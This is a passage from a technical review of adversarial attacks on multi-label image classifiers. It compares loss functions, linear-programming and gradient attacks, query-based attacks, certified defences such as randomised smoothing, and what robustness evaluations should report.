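An attack that uses cross-entropy wastes budget on the labels that are hardest to flip, because the loss gives them the most weight. For an absent label that the attack is trying to add, the weight is one minus the score, so a label at 0.01 gets a weight of 0.99 and one at 0.4 gets 0.6. Van Thiel's alternative, a loss that is linear in the score, gives a label with score p a weight of p(1 − p). The same two labels then get weights of about 0.01 and 0.24, so the attack concentrates on the one closer to its threshold. The linear loss flipped more labels than cross-entropy at small budgets but fewer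 at large ones.

SLAM, the first of his two methods, mixes the two losses:

L = u × (cross-entropy) + (1 − u) × (linear loss).

The weight u is half the share of labels that the attacker expects to flip within the budget. To estimate that share, van Thiel runs trial attacks on the classifier, records how the number of flips grows with the budget, and fits a polynomial to the results. The mixture ranges from almost entirely linear at small budgets to half cross-entropy at the largest.

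CLASS, the second method, keeps cross-entropy but gives most labels a weight of zero. Van Thiel had found that the best number of flips was roughly 0.6 times the number of targets, so CLASS targets about 1.66 labels for each expected flip. It builds the set one label at a time, giving priority to labels close to the threshold and labels whose scores tend to move together. A parameter γ sets the balance between the two criteria. Before adding each label, the search looks four labels ahead and considers four candidates at each stage.

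Van Thiel measures which scores move together by attacking each label separately on 100 images and recording the average change in all the other scores. By his formula, this takes about 100,000 forward and backward passes on Query2Label with COCO, although an attacker needs to do it only once per classifier. The resulting table averages over images, whereas the Jacobian gives the angles between labels for the image under attack.

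These are the average numbers of flips at selected budgets, with the best-performing γ for each classifier:

| Classifier and dataset | Budget | Cross-entropy | SLAM | CLASS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASL, COCO | 0.001 | 4.3 | 7.0 | 10.0 |
| ASL, COCO | 0.006 | 41.7 | 43.2 | 44.1 |
| Query2Label, COCO | 0.024 | 29.1 | 32.1 | 33.7 |
| ASL, NUS-WIDE | 0.028 | 52.0 | 52.0 | 40.4 |
| Query2Label, NUS-WIDE | 0.023 | 11.3 | 18.0 | 15.7 |
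| ASL, VOC2007 | 0.0041 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.3 |

The gains are largest at small budgets. In the first row, CLASS more than doubled the number of flips, while a random subset of targets produced only 4.5, so the choice of labels mattered more than their number. With larger budgets, the attack flipped nearly all 80 labels for ASL on COCO, whichever loss it used.

CLASS flipped fewer labels than the plain attack on ASL with NUS-WIDE at medium budgets. That classifier's scores are poor predictors of how easy a label is to flip, as van Thiel had found when he attacked labels one at a time. SLAM did better because it updates its weights as the scores change, while CLASS fixes its targets before the attack begins.

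Information about label correlations rarely helped. Only Query2Label on COCO gained noticeably from it, and the best γ there was 0.05, which still gave nearly all the weight to the scores. Van Thiel also picked the best γ after seeing the results, so they slightly overstate how well CLASS performs.

SLAM still beat plain cross-entropy with a limit on the Euclidean norm rather than the maximum norm. In one example, a perturbation with a Euclidean norm of 9 flipped 52 labels but changed the image much more obviously than one with a maximum norm of 0.024, which flipped 42.

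### MLA-LP at the same budget

Van Thiel then compared these methods with the earlier multi-label attacks on Query2Label and COCO. Each earlier attack tried to flip all 80 labels. He recorded the largest pixel change it made and gave his own attacks the same budget:

| Earlier attack | Largest change | Its flips | Momentum sign-gradient | SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLA-LP | 0.044 | 12.0 | 46.5 | 47.6 |
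| ML-CW | 0.32 | 76.6 | 73.2 | 73.0 |
| ML-DP | 0.99 | 8.6 | 40.8 | 43.0 |

At MLA-LP's average budget, about 11 brightness steps, the plain momentum attack flipped nearly four times as many labels as MLA-LP. This is strong evidence that MLA-LP is a poor choice for flipping as many labels as possible.

This comparison is weaker evidence about MLA-LP's own task, which is to find a perturbation that flips all 80 labels. The linear programme gets no credit for a smaller perturbation that flips 60. As Van Thiel describes it, the attack also uses only one linearisation, based on scores, whereas the momentum attack computed about 113 successive gradients at the same budget. The Jacobian takes 80 backward passes, so the two attacks needed a similar number, but the momentum attack could correct its direction along the way.

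ML-CW flipped slightly more labels than the momentum attack, with pixel changes of up to 0.32, or about 82 brightness steps. Van Thiel regards perturbations of that size as too visible to count. His version of ML-CW penalises the maximum norm instead of the Euclidean norm, so the result doesn't show how large the original ML-CW's perturbations would be.

The sign-gradient attack can flip fewer labels when given a larger budget. It flipped 73 labels with a budget of 0.32 but only 41 with a budget of 0.99. Any perturbation allowed under the smaller budget is also allowed under the larger one, so the best possible count can't fall. The attack must have found better images at earlier steps and then moved past them. On ASL with NUS-WIDE, the count also fell, from 69 at a budget of 0.086 to 65 at 0.144. Keeping the best image found so far would fix this with almost no extra computation.

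### Showing many labels

Liu and colleagues included MLA-LP, which one of them had helped develop, in their tests of attacks that try to make a classifier output many labels. They attacked ML-GCN, which models how labels occur together, and ML-LIW, a version of Song and colleagues' classifier. They used four datasets with each, for eight combinations of classifier and dataset.

Across these combinations, MLA-LP made two labels appear on 24% to 88% of the images, five labels on 0% to 36% and nine labels on 0% to 14%. It never made all the labels appear. ML-CW and the momentum sign-gradient attack made nine labels appear on at least 92% of the images in every combination. On ML-GCN with COCO, both made all 80 labels appear on more than 99% of the images.

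Even at the lowest target, MLA-LP's success rate overstates what the attack achieved, because some images already had two labels. The VOC2012 images averaged 1.207 labels each, so if every image had at least one, up to 21% could have met the target without any attack. MLA-LP's success rate on ML-LIW with this dataset was 24%.

The gradient attacks had an advantage too. Liu and colleagues let the momentum attack take up to 40 steps of 0.01, which would allow a total change of 0.4 per pixel value unless their software applied a separate cap. MLA-LP looks for the smallest perturbation that meets its constraints. Because they don't report how much the attacks changed the images, the results show which attacks can produce many labels, but not which of them changes the image least.

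On ML-LIW with COCO, ML-DP reached nine labels on 98% of the images, compared with 14% for MLA-LP. But on most other combinations, it did as badly as MLA-LP or worse. A crude solution to the linearised problem, such as ML-DP's, can evidently work well when the goal has no guarded labels and no limit on distortion.

### Whether linearisation is to blame

JMA uses the same linear approximation as MLA-LP and reached ten-flip patterns on which MLA-LP never succeeded. This is the main evidence that the approximation is not too inaccurate for attacks with many flips, despite the results above.

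Gradient attacks also depend on the linear approximation, because each step follows derivatives computed at the current image. The two kinds of attack differ in how far they move the image before computing new derivatives. Van Thiel's steps change each pixel value by a tenth of a brightness level, which is within or close to the range where Szymkowiak and colleagues found the approximation accurate for random directions.

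MLA-LP differs from JMA in several ways that could explain its failures:

- It works on scores or on a loss derived from them, while JMA works on logits. Linearised scores can overshoot on confident labels, which would fit the guarded labels that MLA-LP changed in the five-flip test.
- It minimises the maximum norm, which can increase the error of the approximation.
- The published descriptions of MLA-LP mention nothing like JMA's short, fixed-length steps after a failed attempt.
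- It had at most 100 rounds in Tondi and colleagues' tests, while JMA had 200 or more. That limit may have mattered on InceptionV3, but probably not on ViT-B/16, where successful attacks took only about six rounds.

The most probable causes of MLA-LP's poor results are its use of scores and its lack of step control, but no published comparison isolates them. Tondi and colleagues, van Thiel, and Liu and colleagues all tested MLA-LP on scores or a loss. An evaluator could isolate the causes by running the linear programme on logits, with a margin and a limit on each step, and then changing one of these features at a time. Until someone does, we shouldn't judge linear programming by MLA-LP's results.

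Linearised attacks also have limits. When flipping all 20 labels, JMA needed an average of 1,484 updates per successful attack. It therefore lost the main advantage of solving the linearised problem, which is that a few good steps should be enough.

### Choosing an attack

For an exact pattern with guarded labels and up to about a hundred labels in total, JMA is the best attack to try first. It was faster than ML-CW in every test that Tondi and colleagues ran on such patterns, and usually more successful. A small step size requires a high limit on the number of rounds. ML-CW is a good second attack to try because it doesn't need a Jacobian with independent rows, and it sometimes found smaller perturbations.

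A linear programme on logits makes more sense than JMA when the test limits the change to each pixel value, because JMA's perturbation may exceed the limit even when another successful perturbation would stay within it. The linear programme can also provide multipliers and certificates of infeasibility, whereas a failed gradient attack provides neither.

Momentum sign-gradient is the obvious choice for flipping as many labels as possible within a budget, with SLAM's loss when the budget is small. CLASS can do better, but only if the scores predict well how easily each label flips. Neither method suits an attacker who needs to keep particular labels unchanged.

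With thousands of labels, computing the whole Jacobian at every step is usually too slow. GMLA is a practical compromise because it needs only two gradients per step. None of these methods applies directly when the evaluator has no derivatives. One remaining option is a search based on the classifier's answers, such as that of Chen and colleagues.

An evaluator can also combine the methods by using momentum sign-gradient to find an image with the target pattern, computing the Jacobian there, and solving a linear programme for a nearby image that keeps the pattern with a smaller maximum perturbation. Because the labels already match the target, the programme only has to reduce the perturbation without changing them.

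## What an attack result says about robustness

A perturbation that produces the target pattern on the real network sets an upper limit on the size of the smallest perturbation that can do so. If it changes no pixel value by more than two brightness steps, the classifier can't withstand every change of up to two steps per pixel value to that image. The limit applies only to that image, pattern and norm, and a better attack can only lower it.

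A failed attack does not establish that a network is robust. When Tondi and colleagues tried to flip five labels, MLA-LP failed on every image, while JMA succeeded on up to 95% of images on the same network. An evaluator who had only MLA-LP might have called that network robust. An infeasible linear programme does not establish robustness either, because it rules out a solution only for the linear approximation.

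An evaluator should run several attacks and keep the best result for each image. Suppose one attack succeeds on 60 of 100 images, another on 50, and at least one of the two on 80. Then at most 20 images can be robust, compared with at most 40 if only the better attack had been run. Proving that any of those 20 is robust requires a certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation within the limit works.

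### When gradients mislead

Some classifiers look robust only because their derivatives are useless to an attacker. Multiplying all of a classifier's logits by 100 changes none of their signs, so the classifier gives the same answers on every image and is as easy to fool as before. But a logit of 2 becomes 200, where the score has saturated at 1, so an attack that linearises scores gets a row of zeros for that label. An attack that tries to raise the cross-entropy loss of the current answers also gets zeros, because the slope of that loss for a present label has magnitude 1 − p, which is 0 when the score p is 1.

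Changing the loss exposes this fault. Linearised logits still have a usable gradient, and so does the cross-entropy towards the target pattern if the code computes it directly from the logits. For single-label classifiers, evaluators can use AutoAttack, which adjusts its own step sizes and uses a loss less prone to vanishing gradients. Tondi and colleagues left it out of their comparison because a multi-label version would first need a suitable loss.

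A gradient can also be zero at the image but nonzero nearby. Suppose a label has the logit 10 max(0, x − 0.5) − 0.2 and the image has x = 0.49. The derivative is zero, so the linear programme finds no way to switch the label on, although raising x to 0.52 is enough. If the budget is 0.05, a random starting point within it has a 40% chance of landing above 0.5, where the derivative is 10. Ten random starts would almost certainly include at least one above 0.5.

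Random starts don't help if the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. If the toy network z = 4x₁² − 2x₂ + 0.4 first rounds each pixel value to the nearest 0.05, small changes at (0.5, 0.4) have no effect. The Jacobian is therefore zero, and the linear programme, least squares and gradient descent all fail. Yet lowering the first value by 0.13 and raising the second by 0.13 brings the logit to −0.21. Without the rounding, the attack needed changes of 0.108, so the rounding adds very little robustness. Trying all four combinations of ±0.13 finds the perturbation in at most four queries.

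The ratio check does not work here because the predicted change is zero. Running the attack with a very large budget is a better test. If every pixel value may change by 1, the attacker can replace the image with any other, including a photograph to which the classifier already gives the target pattern, so an attack that still fails is faulty. Another warning sign is success that falls as the budget grows, as it did for van Thiel's sign-gradient attack.

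### Attacks that see only scores or labels

Attacks that use only the classifier's outputs can overcome many of these faults. *GSBA^K* (Reza, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack of the same name that needs the scores of all labels. The attack adds small random noise patterns to the image and records how each target label's score changes. It gives more weight to patterns that move more of the target scores in the same useful direction, and to patterns that move them further. The weighted sum of the patterns estimates the gradient.

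GSBA^K follows this estimate until the attack succeeds, then searches back towards the original image for the point where it starts to succeed. From there, it makes new estimates and moves along curved paths to successful points closer to the original. Because the noise has a finite size, the estimates can sometimes be useful despite rounding, but scores stuck at 0 or 1 would still distort them.

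Reza and colleagues tested GSBA^K on an InceptionV3 classifier with 100 images from VOC2012. The goal was to make chosen wrong labels rank highest, which doesn't guarantee an exact label pattern, because two labels can rank highest without reaching the threshold, and a third can stay above it. With two target labels, 40,000 queries and a perturbation with a Euclidean norm of at most 4 (about two brightness steps per value), GSBA^K succeeded on 83% of the images when the targets were the highest-scoring wrong labels and 53% when they were the lowest-scoring. With 10,000 queries, these rates were 40% and 5%.

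Label-only attacks use even less information. *Multilabel Black-Box Adversarial Attacks Only With Predicted Labels* (Kong, Luo and colleagues, 2025) introduced two. ML-BA adapts an attack that moves along the boundary between success and failure, and ML-LBA uses differential evolution, which improves a population of candidate solutions by combining them.

MLA-CoE, by Chen and colleagues, starts from a large perturbation that already works and shrinks it. A separate object detector finds the object to hide, and the attack blurs that region. If blurring the region fails, the attack can blur the whole image and paste in patches that restore the other labels. It then removes changes in random groups, keeping each removal that leaves the target pattern intact. Finally, it refines the remaining changes by differential evolution, one group of pixel values at a time. The attacker doesn't need access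 to the classifier's training data, but does need other images with the same labels to train the detector.

| Attack | Output it sees | Task | Query limit | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-BA | Labels | Hide one label | 10,000 | 14–35% |
| ML-LBA | Labels | Hide one label | 10,000 | 30–51% |
| MLA-CoE | Labels | Hide one label | 10,000 | 66–91% |
| Square Attack, adapted | Scores | Rank two wrong labels highest | 40,000 | 3–66% |
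| GSBA^K | Scores | Rank two wrong labels highest | 40,000 | 53–83% |

The ranges for the label-only attacks cover two classifiers and two datasets, and the ranges for the score attacks cover three ways of choosing the targets. All the label-only results come from tests by Chen and colleagues, who counted an attack as successful only if the perturbation's Euclidean norm stayed below 38.8.

MLA-CoE's successful perturbations had a reported average size of 2.2 to 3.1 brightness steps (root mean square), while JMA needed only 0.38 to flip about two labels on a similar network. An attack without gradients therefore usually gives a much looser upper limit on the smallest perturbation that works. If it finds a smaller perturbation than the Jacobian methods do, that suggests a problem with the gradients or the code that computes them.

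### What randomised smoothing guarantees

Randomised smoothing certifies a modified version of the classifier, which adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, runs the original network on each, and takes a vote. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved the first tight guarantee for this method, which works with networks of any size or architecture.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and p the probability that the network gives the winning answer on a noisy copy. The vote can't change as long as the Euclidean norm of the perturbation is below

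r = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.99, r is 1.16.

An evaluator could apply this formula to each label's yes-or-no answer separately, and the smallest radius among the labels would then certify the whole pattern. *MultiGuard* (Jia, Qu and Gong, 2022) instead certifies the overlap between the predicted and true labels. The network predicts a fixed number of labels for each noisy copy, and the smoothed classifier outputs the k labels predicted most often. The certificate guarantees that at least e of the image's true labels are among those k for every perturbation with a Euclidean norm of at most R.

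Suppose k = 3 and R = σ, and the network predicts a true label on at least 90% of the noisy copies and the third most frequent wrong label on at most 3%. A perturbation within R can shift each probability by at most one standard deviation on the bell curve, so the true label's share is still at least 61% and that wrong label's is at most 19%. At most two wrong labels can therefore overtake the true one, which keeps it among the top three.

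Jia and colleagues get stronger guarantees by considering several true labels together, because an attacker may be able to push either of two labels out of the top three but not both. On VOC2007 with R = 0.5, this approach raised certified recall, the share of true labels guaranteed to appear in the output, from 48.8% to 66.4%. Certified precision was 31.3%, so the certificate guaranteed an average of just under one correct label among the three predicted.

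These guarantees don't specify which true labels will still be predicted, and they don't prevent false detections. They also cover only very small changes. At the certified limit, a Euclidean norm of 0.5, a change spread evenly over a 448 by 448 image alters each value by 0.16 of a brightness step. A linear programming attack that changes nearly every value by one whole step has a norm of about 3, six times the limit.

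The certificate is also statistical, because the evaluator estimates p from a sample. Jia and colleagues used 1,000 noisy copies of each image and a confidence level of 99.9%. Even if all 1,000 copies agreed on one of 20 labels, the evaluator could conclude at that level only that p is at least 0.990, so certifying a much larger radius requires more samples. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls the long running time the method's main weakness. More noise increases the radius for a given p but makes the network less accurate, a trade-off that *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes as inherent.

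The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, so attacking the original network doesn't test it. The guarantee also covers only changes added to the pixels, not rotation or cropping. *Position* (2025) argues more generally that certified robustness doesn't yet imply security.

### Later certificates

*Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (2024) later applied multi-label smoothing to hidden marks in images. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) certifies multi-label classifiers against an attacker who can change one small region of the image in any way. It treats each one as a set of yes-or-no classifiers, one per label, and protects them with PatchCleanser, an existing defence that covers parts of the image with masks.

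Certifying each label separately is too pessimistic, because one patch can't be in two places. Suppose a patch in the bottom left corner could hide "dog" and "bicycle", while only a patch near the top could hide "people". None of the three labels can be certified on its own, but any single patch must leave at least one of them intact. On COCO, using this argument raised certified average precision, a summary of precision across recall levels, from 41.8% to 44.9% for patches covering about 2% of the image. Average precision on clean images fell from 91.1% to 85.3%.

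Jacob and colleagues consider only patches, so their certificates don't apply to the faint changes across the whole image that linear programming attacks make.

### A linear programme that bounds every output

Linear programming can also produce certificates by using a bounding programme, which allows every output that the network could produce within the budget, along with some that it couldn't. The attack's programme can't produce a certificate because it replaces the network with its tangent, a linear approximation that may overestimate or underestimate the network's outputs.

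For a ReLU network, the evaluator first works out the range of each unit's input, from l to u. If the range includes zero, the programme replaces the unit's output h = max(0, p) with three inequalities:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ p, h ≤ u(p − l)/(u − l).

These describe a triangle that contains the true bent line. The programme then looks for the lowest possible logit.

The earlier one-unit network shows the difference. Its logit is z = 4h + 0.1, with h = max(0, 10x₁ + 10x₂ − 9.8), and the image is (0.5, 0.5). The attack's programme predicts that changes of 0.01125 will remove the label, but they don't. With a budget of 0.05, the unit's input lies between −0.8 and 1.2. The bounding programme requires h to be at least zero, so the logit can't fall below 0.1, which proves that no perturbation within the budget removes the label.

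The bounding programme can be too conservative, giving a lowest logit that no real image produces. Suppose another label has the logit 0.1 + h − h′, where h′ is a second unit identical to h. The two always cancel, so the logit is always 0.1. But the programme treats the units separately and allows h = 0 and h′ = 0.48 when their shared input is zero, so its lowest logit is −0.38.

A solution to the attack's programme gives a candidate perturbation that the evaluator can check on the real network, but infeasibility proves nothing about the network. If a bounding programme is infeasible once the target pattern is added, no perturbation within the budget can produce that pattern, but a solution may be an artefact of the triangle relaxation.

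In a deep network, the slack from each layer feeds into the next, and the programme needs variables for the hidden units as well as the pixels. Jia and colleagues chose smoothing partly because it scales to large networks.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training aims to make a network more robust by attacking its training images and teaching it to classify the altered images correctly. It does not certify that the network is robust, so the evaluator has to attack the trained network again. Evidence for multi-label classifiers is limited. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, adversarial training reduced the number of flips, but by less than the rank penalty did.

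Multi-label training also requires choosing which attack patterns to train on. A network trained only on attacks that hide objects has not been trained directly against attacks that add them, so an evaluator should test patterns that the training left out. The test attack should also use more steps than the training attack, because a network can learn to defeat one weak attack by distorting its gradients near the training images.

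Learning which labels occur together may make a classifier less robust. *Attack Transferability Characterization for Adversarially Robust Multi-label Classification* (2021) derives a bound on the risk from attacks and concludes that capturing label correlations improves accuracy on clean images but can help an attack on one label spread to others. It proposes penalising this spread during training, which makes the classifier more robust but somewhat less accurate. Defences that check for incoherent labels rely on the same correlations.

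### What to report

To interpret a success rate, a reader needs to know which weights, preprocessing and thresholds the model used, its accuracy on clean images, and which labels the attack had to flip, had to keep or could change freely. The reader also needs to know how the evaluator chose those labels. In Reza and colleagues' tests, choosing different target labels changed the success rate by 30 percentage points.

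A perturbation's norm means little without the pixel scale. MLA-CoE's largest pixel changes averaged about 0.5. That is about 64 brightness steps on a scale from −1 to 1, which fits the root mean square figures, but about 128 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The budget includes computation as well as distortion. For attacks like ML-CW that try several penalty weights, Tondi and colleagues count only the updates made with the final weight, and note that running time better reflects the actual computation. A report should give the total numbers of forward passes, backward passes, queries and restarts, along with the step size, the margin, the rule for recomputing the Jacobian and any time limit.

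Results should include failures, sorted by cause: infeasible programme, dependent Jacobian rows, no rounds left, or solver error. A good way to include them in the distortion figures is to count each failure as infinite distortion and report the median over all images. That median is finite for an attack that succeeds on 66% of the images, but not for one that succeeds on 14%. The uncertainty in the success rate depends on the number of images. With 100 images, a success rate of 66% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 56% to 75%.

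To measure the final success rate, the evaluator should round every value to a whole brightness step, save the image without lossy compression, reload it and run the complete classifier, including any resizing. Rounding may remove a perturbation as small as JMA's average of 0.38 steps. If the attack modified a 448 by 448 input resized from a larger photograph, the result applies only to an attacker who can supply the resized image.
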